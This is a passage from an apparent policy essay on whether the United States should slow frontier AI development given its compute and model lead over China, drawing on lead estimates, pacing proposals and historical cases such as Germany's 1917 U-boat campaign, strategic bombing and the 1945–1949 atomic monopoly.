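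That is close to the square root of 3.5. The estimate implies that an American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute as the Chinese laboratory, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast, and it would still have over 40% of its compute left for safety, security and customers.

The estimate assumes that the compute ratio lasts, that compute turns into research speed at this rate, and that China cannot simply take the results. Parrack takes up three objections. The first is that China might pool its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies each held a fifth of the country's compute, each would still have 1.8 times as much as all of China, but a company with a ninth of it would only match China. The second and most serious objection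 is that export controls might fail during a slowdown, because the argument does not hold without the compute advantage. If the ratio fell from nine to three and each laboratory's edge shrank in proportion, the speed advantage would fall from 1.9 to about 1.1. The third is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. At 1.9 times the speed, it could make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months, unless a more capable Chinese model had by then sped up Chinese research as well.

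In his September essay, Amodei argues that any slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slow by more than that, he warns, Chinese projects will pull ahead, take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and perhaps be able to dominate democracies militarily. Under this rule, as in Aschenbrenner's plan for a six-month pause, a lead provides time for safety work.

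In the same essay, Amodei writes that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it added "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. But if the American lead is six to nine months, democracies acting alone cannot gain a year without breaking the rule. They would have to lengthen the lead or get China to slow down too.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would, among other things, bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's answer on China was that there are other ways to restrain Chinese developers and that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks that Anthropic's safety standards are still woefully inadequate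 and that by staying at the front it draws others into racing.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the waiting period and estimated what it would achieve. Larsen and Dean (2026), Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a similar estimate for a stricter measure. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they want companies to disclose how they use their compute, let auditors check, and keep the share used to make models more capable under a cap.

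| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run (the long first stage of training), with other research continuing | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

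All of these are medians or rough estimates from uncertain models. They suggest that the measures Amodei favours would fit inside a lead of six to nine months and that the 15% cap would not, at least if China kept up its pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that China would slow down too, since its companies would have less to copy or steal. If each month of American delay slowed China by a quarter of a month, a nine-month lead would cover a one-year delay. A six-month lead would cover it only if each month slowed China by at least half a month.

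Lifland's main criticism is that even a year is too little. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, which requires an international deal. Lifland proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resuming as slowly as possible only if China is determined to race regardless. Leavy objects from the opposite side, arguing that the plan helps Beijing. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's proposal fearmongering, though Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, expect this position could change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

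Slowing down also requires American companies to agree. They have not settled what would count as a "paced" company, and Leicht and Singer warn that if one major developer refuses, nearly all of the risk remains. The race model predicts the same thing, because only the winner's safety level counts in it. The United States could therefore have enough of a lead to slow down and still be unable to get its companies to do so.

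### How long technological leads last

If haste does produce a lead of a few months, the value of that lead depends on how quickly a rival can catch up. Some military leads have been short. Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made its predecessors obsolete, in December 1906, and Germany commissioned its own first ship of that type in October 1909. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years. The American lead in stealth aircraft lasted much longer. The F-117, the first operational aircraft designed to be nearly invisible to radar, first flew in 1981, and China's J-20 did not enter service until 2017.

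Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, use the battleship and the stealth fighter to explain the difference. They argue that a copied design is far less useful than it was a century ago because modern weapons are so much more complex. An imitator has to make an aircraft's shape, materials, engines, sensors and software work together, and much of the knowledge of how to do that exists only in the experience of engineers and firms that have done it. The imitator also needs its own suppliers, laboratories and test facilities to use what it has learned. China took a long time to build a stealth fighter even with a good deal of stolen information about American fighters. Part of the delay came from a late start. China was poor in 1981 and was not trying to build such an aircraft, so the 36-year gap overstates how hard the imitation was.

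Advanced chipmaking is a similar case. The best chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits with light, and only the Dutch company ASML has ever made the machines. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, will still be behind in 2027 and 2028 and will take many years to catch up fully.

AI resembles both kinds of technology. A trained model is a file of numbers, known as weights, and anyone who obtains the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Training methods also spread easily. The chips, however, are extremely hard to imitate. The long lead is therefore in compute, and it comes from decades of work by ASML, chip designers and chip factories. An AI laboratory doesn't lengthen that lead by skipping safety tests. Doing so can extend only its lead in models, which rivals can copy.

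### How far behind China is

Recent estimates of the American lead in models range from a few months to nine months. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead. A reader commenting on Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, calculated a lead of six months from an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on October 23, scored 162. The first American model to exceed that score was GPT-5.5 Pro, on April 23. Abu Baker concludes that American laboratories could pause for a month without much risk of losing the lead.

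The estimates differ partly because a lead measured this way changes from day to day. It is shortest when a new Chinese model comes out and grows until the next one does. Estimates based on public models also miss anything either side has built but not released. Counting the lead in months can mislead too, because six months is a bigger gap in ability when progress is fast. People also disagree about what to compare. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that the United States could have the best model for difficult mathematics while China has AI at work in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, and asks on which capabilities a country leads, by how much and for how long. Amodei's rule depends on a single number for the lead, and there may not be one.

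Estimates of America's advantage over China in compute also vary. Parrack puts it at nine to one and Wang at about seven to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses ten to one and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would change the race by only 1 or 2%. The gap in chip production looks larger. The Decoder reports an analysis, cited by Anthropic, in which Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China has more compute than those figures imply, because its companies also use smuggled chips and data centres abroad. Even at the lowest ratio, the gap in compute is much larger than the gap in models, which raises the question of how Chinese laboratories stay so close.

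### Copying, theft and open weights

American companies blame distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap by distilling without permission. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, and Shultz regards it as a business problem for the companies, not a threat to national security. But the claim is plausible, because a laboratory that pays for a stronger model's answers benefits from experiments that someone else ran.

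Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* offers a useful test for any method of catching up: whether it helps laboratories with little compute much more than those with a lot. If a new technique helps both equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. DeepSeek's efficient techniques therefore do not close the gap for long if American laboratories can adopt them too. Distillation passes the test because the leader has no better model to learn from, so only followers can use it. For the same reason, it brings a follower close to the leader but not past it. Epoch AI adds that catching up makes it easier for a laboratory to leap ahead later.

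A rival can catch up faster through theft. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China or another state can steal model weights or research secrets, and notes that the leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a state's spies. In *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast, Chinese developers are about six months behind in mid-2026 and only two months behind after they steal an American model. They then advance more slowly than the Americans because they have less compute.

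Good security also takes time, and it is one of the first things a company in a hurry neglects. A laboratory that gains two months by postponing its security work could lose its whole lead to a single theft. Parrack counts time for security among the main benefits of slowing down.

Companies that publish their weights give up this part of the lead voluntarily. Anyone can download an open model, study it and build on it, and the developer can't cut off their access. Most leading American companies don't publish their best weights, so open models have done more to spread abilities one step behind the frontier than to let anyone reach it. Closing the other routes, as Anthropic wants to do, requires no cut in safety work, and the security needed to stop theft is a kind of safety work.

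### Whether self-improvement makes a lead permanent

The best reply to this is that earlier leads did not compound, since a battleship, for example, could not help design the next one. If AI systems build their successors, the leader's advantage might grow until nobody can catch up. According to a summary by IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies said in a July 2026 letter that the companies were close to fully automating AI research.

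Whether a lead compounds depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. A laboratory that stays six months behind another on the same path can still see the gap in ability change. If both progress by one unit a month, a leader at 12 units and a follower at 6 will be at 24 and 18 a year later, so the leader goes from twice as capable to a third more capable. If ability doubles every three months, the leader stays four times as capable. If each doubling comes sooner than the last, the ratio grows without limit. A leader 12 months from the point where progress explodes, with a follower 18 months from it, might be 1.5 times as capable now, twice as capable in six months and seven times as capable in eleven. Only in this last case does a short lead become something like a permanent one, and only then could a few weeks gained by haste matter enormously.

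There is evidence that progress is speeding up. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In another analysis, from November, METR calculated that the error OpenAI's base models make when predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

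The case for diminishing returns is that ideas get harder to find and AI researchers still need chips for their experiments. Parrack's estimate roughly combines these two effects. If research speed rises with the square root of research capacity, AI that is twice as efficient makes research 1.41 times as fast. Progress accelerates only if the next doubling of efficiency takes less than 1.41 times as much work as the last. METR's findings suggest that AI research was below that threshold in 2026, but they don't show that it will stay there, because a one-time gain from automating the easiest work would also look like a sudden doubling of speed. Outsiders also can't check the first finding in detail, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

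A lead might not become permanent even if progress keeps accelerating. Amodei writes that self-improvement is starting across the industry, so several companies are speeding up together and none has yet left the others behind. A follower that distils or steals a self-improving leader's models also benefits in part from the leader's acceleration. The evidence does support a growing gap in ability for any laboratory that cannot copy. If Chinese laboratories are still about six months behind while the leaders move twice as fast, the gap in ability is roughly twice what it would have been at the old pace.

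Compute limits both what a thief can do with a stolen model and how much a leader can gain by rushing. If AI progress is about to accelerate sharply, a few weeks gained by cutting safety could be worth more than ever. But developers would also have the least time in those weeks to check whether each new model is under control, which Amodei gives as a main reason to slow down. A 60-to-90-day wait before a model can help build its successor would slow the part of development that compounds, and companies could keep using and selling their existing models.

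## Earlier weapons that were expected to decide wars

Even if a country gains a lead in AI and keeps it for a year or two, the lead may not be decisive. People have often claimed that a weapon would be decisive, and some wrote down beforehand what it would do and by when, so we can compare their forecasts with the results. Germany's submarine campaign of 1917 is the clearest case. The German navy calculated how many tons of shipping it had to sink to win, and Germany's leaders accepted that the campaign would bring war with the United States.

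### Germany's submarine gamble

At the end of 1916 the war on land was a stalemate, and a British naval blockade was slowly starving Germany. German submarines, or U-boats, were sinking merchant ships, but the rules usually required them to give a warning first. Germany followed these rules largely to keep the United States out of the war. In December Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the Admiralty Staff, asked the army's leaders to help him get rid of the rules. In *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, Holtzendorff (1916) promised that sinking ships without warning would force Britain to ask for peace within five months.

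Holtzendorff began with the ships that supplied Britain. The country had about 20 million tons of merchant shipping, but the armed forces, the coastal trade, repairs and Britain's allies took up most of it. From port statistics he estimated that 6.75 million tons of British shipping were carrying goods to and from the country, along with 0.9 million tons from its allies and at least 3 million from neutral countries. He put the total at 10.75 million tons. U-boats would sink 600,000 tons a month, and fear would keep two fifths of the neutral ships away, which was another 1.2 million tons. In five months Britain would lose

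(5 × 0.6 + 1.2) / 10.75 = 39%

of the shipping it depended on. If the U-boats kept to the old rules they would sink 400,000 tons a month, and Britain would lose about 18%.

The new campaign was supposed to remove an extra 2.2 million tons, but 1.2 million of that came from the guess about how frightened neutral shipowners would be. The inference that a 39% loss would lead to surrender was even weaker. The 1916 harvest had been poor in North America, so Britain would have to fetch wheat from as far away as Australia, which would take more ships. Holtzendorff's experts calculated that Britain had about three months' supply. He was sure it could not stretch this by rationing, because it lacked the officials and its people lacked the discipline. Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, compares the group behind these figures, which included bankers, grain merchants and an economics professor,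 to a modern think tank.

Holtzendorff wrote that Germany should do everything it could to avoid war with the United States, but argued that such a war would make little difference. He claimed that American troops could not cross in large numbers without ships, that American money could not replace sunken tonnage, and that German crews would disable the German ships held in American ports before anyone else could use them. He predicted that Britain would give in before August 1 and that America would then support the peace. An editor's note to *Chief of the Admiralty Staff Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff*, another translation of the memorandum, quotes Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, the army's commander, as saying on January 8, 1917, that he fully expected war with America and that "The situation cannot get any worse." Germany's leaders approved the campaign the next day, and it began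 on February 1.

This reasoning closely resembles the argument for racing. Suppose victory is worth 1 to Germany and defeat 0, and the campaign has probability p of working. If it fails, America is in the war and Germany probably loses, so the gamble is worth about p. If a compromise peace is worth 0.5, the gamble is better only if p is above 0.5. Holtzendorff never made this comparison. He called success certain, which sets p at 1, and he called a peace of mutual exhaustion fatal for Germany, which sets the value of the alternative near 0. People who assume that coming second in AI is as bad as a catastrophe also set the value of the alternative near 0.

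The U-boats did almost exactly what Holtzendorff had promised, but Britain kept fighting. The outcomes below come from Herwig, except the total number of American troops, which comes from Havern (2020), in *Ensuring the Lifeline to Victory*.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly sinkings, first four months | 600,000 tons | 629,862 tons |
| Monthly sinkings, next two months | 500,000 tons | 506,069 tons |
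| British rationing | Impossible | Mild rationing, and a "war bread" of mixed flours that saved about 13 weeks' wheat flour |
| German ships in American ports | Disabled | 18 large ones carried almost half of the 962,000 soldiers the US Navy escorted to France |
| American troops | Too few to matter in time | 225,000 in France by the end of 1917, and more than 2 million in all |
| Britain asks for peace | By August 1, 1917 | Never |

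Allied shipping losses peaked in April 1917. Roads to the Great War (2022) puts them at 860,334 tons that month, and Wreck of the Week's *Diary of the War* quotes 882,227 from Lloyd's records. In the four months before the campaign, the Allies lost between 308,000 and 341,000 tons a month, according to WWI Today. That April, Admiral John Jellicoe, the professional head of the Royal Navy, told the American admiral William Sims that the Germans would win unless the losses stopped, and that he could see no solution. Well-informed people on both sides therefore thought the forecast might come true.

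Holtzendorff's experts had thought of a modern economy as a precision machine that a few missing parts would stop. Herwig prefers the economic historian Avner Offer's description of "a self-repairing mechanism". The British government gave grain priority on the remaining ships, and four ships a day could carry all the grain the country needed. It also forced farmers to plough up grassland, which raised net food output by 2.3 million tons. Holtzendorff had expected coal mines to close for lack of Scandinavian timber to hold up their roofs, but the government put off building houses and sent the wood to the mines. Germany also weakened the blockade by letting the Dutch and the Scandinavians keep trading with Britain.

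Herwig also blames the size of the U-boat fleet. A naval study in 1914 had estimated that a campaign around Britain would need at least 222 boats. Germany had 111 when the campaign started and kept about 32 on patrol at any time. It had ordered no new boats between September 1915 and May 1916, and its shipyards finished 12 boats on time, 50 about six months late and 114 about nine months late. More boats would have sunk more ships, but Germany had enough to meet the target on which Holtzendorff based his promise, so his main mistake was overestimating what meeting it would achieve.

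### How convoys beat the U-boats

In a convoy, merchant ships sail together with warships as escorts. The Royal Navy already protected its own fleet and troopships this way, but in January 1917 the Admiralty advised against convoys for merchant ships wherever submarines might attack, arguing that a larger group made a better target. Merchant captains said they could not keep formation. *Naval Operations* (Newbolt, 1931), the British official history, also describes how the Admiralty overestimated the number of escorts needed. To discourage the Germans, it had been publishing a figure of about 2,500 voyages a week in each direction, which included every port call by small coastal vessels. Its staff used that figure to work out how many escorts convoys would need, and concluded that there were too few destroyers. Commander Reginald Henderson checked with the Ministry of Shipping and found that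 only 120 to 140 ocean-going ships arrived and left each week.

The Admiralty approved convoys on April 27. By the end of September, 2,095 ships had crossed the danger zone under the new system, and 20 had sunk. British losses fell from an average of 438,000 tons a month between April and June to 196,000 in September. Germany had 47 U-boats at work in the Channel and the Atlantic in July and 53 in September, so a shortage of attackers cannot explain the fall. Newbolt thinks convoys saved most ships by being hard to find. A submarine can see 20 ships in formation from only slightly farther away than it can see one, so most U-boat captains waiting on a shipping route now saw nothing.

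American entry helped make this possible. A neutral United States might have refused to let convoys gather in its ports. Of the 66 destroyers that reinforced the western escort bases by September, 36 were American. US government loans also solved Britain's growing difficulty in paying for American supplies. Holtzendorff had considered the soldiers, money and cargo ships America could provide, but he apparently overlooked its escorts.

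But convoys came too late to explain why Britain was still fighting on August 1. The official tables in *Convoy System* list only 60 ships in Atlantic convoys in June 1917 and 266 in July, compared with 1,075 in September. Britain survived the months covered by the forecast mainly by adapting at home. Convoys then stopped the U-boats from wearing Britain down over the following year, which might well have happened if sinkings had continued at the April rate.

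Some Germans saw the problem early. The Spectator (1917) quotes a secret memorandum of February 1916 in which the treasury secretary, Karl Helfferich, warned that the navy had not proved its case and that the plan might hurt Germany more than Britain. But according to Herwig, even the plan's critics mostly argued about Holtzendorff's figures. In July 1917 the politician Matthias Erzberger instead counted the whole world's shipping, since the Allies could draw on it, and calculated that even with a high estimate of sinkings, 78% of the 1914 total would remain at the end of the year. Hindenburg was still promising then that the U-boats would win, but he wanted the newspapers to stop naming a date.

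### Bombing cities

After the war, many people came to believe that bombers could decide a war, as the U-boats had not. Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, set out the theory in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He thought no defence could stop bombers, because the attackers could choose where and when to strike. He argued that an air force should destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground and then attack cities with explosives, fire and gas. He expected terrified civilians to force their government to make peace before its army had mobilised. Douhet calculated that 20 tons of bombs would destroy everything inside a circle 500 metres across, so ten aircraft carrying two tons each could destroy one such area per flight.

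Some of this confidence came from bombing in the colonies. A New Statesman review (2017) of a book by the historian Thomas Hippler describes how Britain's bombing of rebels in places such as Iraq and Afghanistan between the wars became a model for the later bombing of cities. Those rebels had no air force and no factories to hide or repair.

British planners used the theory to forecast casualties. The Air Staff based its estimate of 50 casualties per ton of bombs on a small number of German raids on London in 1917 and 1918, and most senior officials in the civilian departments that used the estimate did not know where it came from. In 1937 a government committee prepared for a 60-day attack that might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, which at 50 casualties per ton implies 36,000 tons of bombs. Germany dropped about twice that weight on Britain during the whole of the Second World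 War and killed about 60,000 civilians, which is less than one death per ton, compared with the almost 17 the planners had expected.

Experts were also wrong to expect panic. Psychiatrists had predicted more mental casualties than physical ones, but The Spectator (1950), in a review of Richard Titmuss's official history, reports that their consulting rooms were empty once the bombing began and that officials had to coax people into leaving the cities. The forecast still influenced events, because British ministers who expected ruin within weeks had one more reason to give way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia in 1938. Historians disagree about how much this mattered.

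The Allies then tested the theory on Germany on a far larger scale, dropping about 2.7 million tons of bombs in Europe. *The RAF Bombing Campaign in Germany* (Rahder, 1988) puts the number of German civilians killed at 300,000 to 600,000. For the first years British bombers mostly missed. An official study of aerial photographs in 1941 found that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. American planners hoped that destroying a few essential industries would bring down the rest, much as Holtzendorff had hoped with wheat and mine timber. In October 1943 they sent 291 bombers against the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt and lost 60. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that the attacks on ball-bearing factories had no measurable effect on essential German war production, because the Germans had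 used up stocks, moved machines and redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings. German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and the middle of 1944. The Survey also found that bombing had badly damaged morale, but that demoralised people went on working.

Even so, the same investigators called Allied air power decisive in western Europe. Their best evidence came from the attacks on Germany's synthetic fuel plants, which began in May 1944. The plants' output fell from 316,000 tons a month when the attacks began to 17,000 tons in September, and German aircraft and tanks ran short of fuel. By then the Allies had long-range fighters to protect the bombers, and their armies were advancing on Germany from both sides. Defending German cities had also tied up guns and fighters that the army needed. Bombing contributed a great deal to victory, but more slowly and expensively than Douhet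 had promised, and more by weakening Germany's armed forces than by breaking its people's will.

Douhet could still be right about other wars. Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) examined every strategic air campaign from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War, 40 cases in all (Pape 2022, *Hammer and Anvil*). Pape counts coercion as successful only if the target gives in while it can still fight, so Germany's total defeat in 1945 counts as a failure of coercion. He found that bombing succeeded when it attacked the enemy's military strategy, and that attacks on its economy, people or leaders did not produce success. He argues that even Japan's surrender in 1945 fits this pattern, because Japan had lost the means to defeat an invasion. A critic in War on the Rocks objects that historians have since reinterpreted the cases Pape relies on.

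Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, examined every attempt to coerce a target with air power between 1917 and 1999. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) reports that 19 of the 53 attempts in their study succeeded (36%). Horowitz and Reiter used a statistical model to estimate how several factors together changed the chance of success. Coercion worked more often when the target's armed forces were vulnerable, and less often when the attacker demanded a change of leadership. The vulnerability of civilians and the target's type of government made no difference.

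With only 53 cases, the model could easily miss a modest effect. If the cases were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%, but they are not, because governments choose when to bomb. A newer dataset, described in *Understanding the impact of air power*, covers interstate wars from 1914 to 2003 and is meant to help researchers study both that choice and its results. Still, both studies provide some evidence against Douhet's main claim that civilian suffering makes governments give in.

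Germany tried the idea a last time in 1944, attacking London with V-1 flying bombs and then V-2 rockets. Within about two months, British defenders were shooting down most of the V-1s, using radar and shells that exploded near their targets. Nobody could shoot down a V-2, but each rocket carried only about a ton of explosive and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Germany fired a little over 3,000 of them in the whole war, while the Royal Air Force dropped more than 4,800 tons of bombs on Dortmund in a single raid on March 12, 1945.

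### When the better weapon did win

In 1866 Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks. Prussian infantry had the needle gun, a rifle loaded from the rear, which a soldier could fire about five times a minute while lying down. The Austrians had to stand up to load their rifles from the muzzle and managed one or two shots a minute. At the battle of Königgrätz Austria and its allies lost about 44,000 men, half of them as prisoners, and Prussia lost about 9,000. Prussia had adopted the needle gun in 1841, and the Austrians had seen it used in 1864, when the two countries fought Denmark together, but their commanders still sent men forward in dense columns to attack with the bayonet. By 1870 Prussia had lost this advantage, because the French had a rifle with about twice the needle gun's range. Prussia still beat France, with better artillery, more men and better planning.

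The most lopsided results came from colonial wars. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns, artillery and gunboats killed more than 10,000 men in a morning and lost about 50. Defenders did much better where they could buy modern weapons. In 1896, an Ethiopian army with imported rifles and artillery destroyed an Italian invasion force at Adwa.

Advocates of racing most often cite the 1991 Gulf War, as Aschenbrenner does. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that American technology was essential to the result but not sufficient. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, and losses were also low among US Marines who fought in much older tanks than the army's. Iraqi units had dug their positions badly, posted too few lookouts and missed most of their shots. Biddle used computer simulations of one tank battle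 to argue that American losses would have been much higher if either the Iraqis had avoided these mistakes or the Americans had lacked their best equipment. Mistakes led to heavier losses against advanced weapons than they had against older ones. The victory freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years.

### How far to trust these cases

These cases are hand-picked, so their success rate would mean little. People remember a weapon that failed to win a war mainly if someone had loudly promised it would. Few people made formal predictions about the Prussian needle gun, so a search for failed forecasts will find Holtzendorff's but miss that rifle. A fair sample would include every weapon that planners expected to decide a war, with the forecasts recorded in advance. The studies of air campaigns come closest because they try to include every case of one kind.

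Desperate countries are more likely to bet on a single weapon, and Germany was desperate in both 1917 and 1944, so its failures may be weak evidence of what a rich country with a broad lead could do. Among the successes, Britain in Sudan and the coalition in the Gulf were much stronger than their opponents in almost every way and would probably have won with somewhat worse weapons. A contest between the United States and China lies between these extremes, because both countries have large industries and capable scientists. The fight between Britain and Germany is a closer match, and it is also the case where the two sides adapted to each other most.

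### Why decisive weapons disappoint

These cases are most useful for showing how the forecasts went wrong, because the same mechanisms might affect a lead in AI.

Countermeasures are the most common reason these weapons failed to decide wars. A country under attack has a strong incentive to find one, and it often takes fewer resources than the weapon. Convoys, for example, mostly rearranged ships that the Allies already had. The delay before the countermeasure works matters most. The U-boat campaign had about seven months before convoys were fully working, and the V-1 campaign had about two months before countermeasures to it were. A lead in AI would have to produce its results faster than the rival could adapt. Aschenbrenner thinks it would, at least if AI speeds up its own development.

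Weapons also have to exist in large numbers to decide a war. Germany had too few U-boats in 1917, and its rockets in the Second World War carried too little explosive to matter. This limit applies less to AI models, because copying a model costs almost nothing once the chips to run it are in place. It still applies to drones, missiles and anything else a model might design.

A new weapon also needs an organisation that wants it. Michael Horowitz, who worked with Reiter on the bombing study, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its cost and on how much an organisation must change to use it. Countries that manage the hardest changes gain an advantage, even if they were not the inventors. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but the United States and Japan went furthest in building their navies around them. Admiral Alfred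 von Tirpitz, who built up the German fleet, spent little on submarines before 1914 because he wanted the money for battleships. According to Herwig, a senior German admiral was planning a "special cemetery" for the U-boats after the war in the spring of 1917, at the height of the campaign. Defenders can be just as slow to change. Breemer (2010), in *Defeating the U-boat*, treats Britain's refusal to consider convoys as evidence that military culture can block a solution even when the country's survival is at stake. Hegseth's demand that the armed forces get new AI models within 30 days suggests that the Pentagon also sees adoption as a bottleneck.

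Biddle extended his argument about tactics in *Military Power* (2004). He argues that armies since about 1918 have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, keeping reserves well behind the front and combining infantry, tanks and artillery. He calls this the modern system and finds that it explains results better than numbers or technology alone. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with more than 1,000 tanks after a heavy air bombardment. The German defences were about ten miles deep, and the attack stopped after roughly seven miles, having lost several hundred tanks. In the spring of 1918, German troops broke through British lines with few technical advantages because they used better methods against a shallow and badly organised defence.

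Horowitz and Reiter's results suggest that threatening civilians does not help an attacker, which is a weaker claim than that attacks harden resistance. Titmuss's evidence is about people coping, which they can do without becoming defiant. There is better evidence for the danger that an attack brings in new enemies, as the U-boat attacks did in 1917. In the race for AI, this would mean that an attempt at dominance drives other countries to side with the rival.

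Advocates of racing can reply that superintelligence would remove many of these obstacles because, unlike any earlier weapon, it could invent tactics, plan factories and predict countermeasures. This argument is strongest for tactics, where the obstacle is mostly knowledge. It is weaker for adoption, because commanders would have to trust the system enough to let it change how they fight, and skipping safety tests would give them less reason to trust it. It is weakest for production, because even perfect plans need machines, materials and time. The rival would also have AI, perhaps only several months behind, to help it find countermeasures.

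## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after Hiroshima, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Nobody had a defence against them, and the one plausible rival, the Soviet Union, had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. No country has since had such a one-sided lead in such a powerful weapon, so these years are the closest historical test of what advocates of racing expect from AI. If a lead that large makes other states comply and brings agreements on a dangerous technology, there should be signs of both between August 1945 and August 1949.

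### What officials expected

American officials disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. Groves believed that uranium was scarce and tried to keep it under Western control. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, the historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*. As late as July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

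Bush and Conant came close to predicting when the Soviet Union would have a bomb because physicists in several countries had been following the same lines of research since 1939. Groves was wrong about Soviet access to uranium because hardly anyone had looked for the ore. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get uranium, but in 1946 its prospectors found very large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. People who expect a lack of chips to hold China back are making a similar assumption, though the machines that make advanced chips are much harder to get than ore.

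James Byrnes, President Truman's secretary of state, expected the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with. The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* quotes the diary of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who wrote that Byrnes wanted "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket" at the first postwar meeting of foreign ministers. Stimson had called the bomb a master card in May 1945, but he had changed his mind and now wanted to offer Moscow a direct deal in which both sides would stop weapons work and the United States might lock away its existing bombs. He warned that Soviet distrust would grow if Americans negotiated with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

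The cabinet was unenthusiastic about Stimson's plan. Polls that month found that about 70% of the public and over 90% of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. Over the next few months, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), more prominent officials came to think that the United States could and should keep its monopoly.

### How many bombs there were

The arsenal behind this diplomacy was tiny. The table gives the number of bombs from declassified American figures.

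| Date | American bombs | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 2 | The foreign ministers' meeting in London fails |
| Mid-1946 | 9 | Soviet troops leave Iran, and the United States proposes international control |
| Mid-1947 | 13 | Communists force out Hungary's prime minister |
| Mid-1948 | 50 | Communists have taken over Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet blockade of Berlin begins |
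| Mid-1949 | 170 | The blockade has ended, and the first Soviet test is weeks away |

Even these numbers overstate the arsenal's strength, because most of the bombs were sets of parts. A bomb of the Nagasaki type took 39 men more than two days to assemble, and for a time the armed forces had no assembly teams. As late as 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry one, all in a single unit in New Mexico. Planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), and someone present when Truman learned in 1947 how many the country had remembered how grim he looked. Hardly anyone else knew the number. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law on atomic energy, complained that only a few people could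 say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

### How Stalin responded

In Holloway's account, Stalin's priorities were to get a bomb as quickly as possible and, until then, to deny the Americans any diplomatic benefit from theirs.

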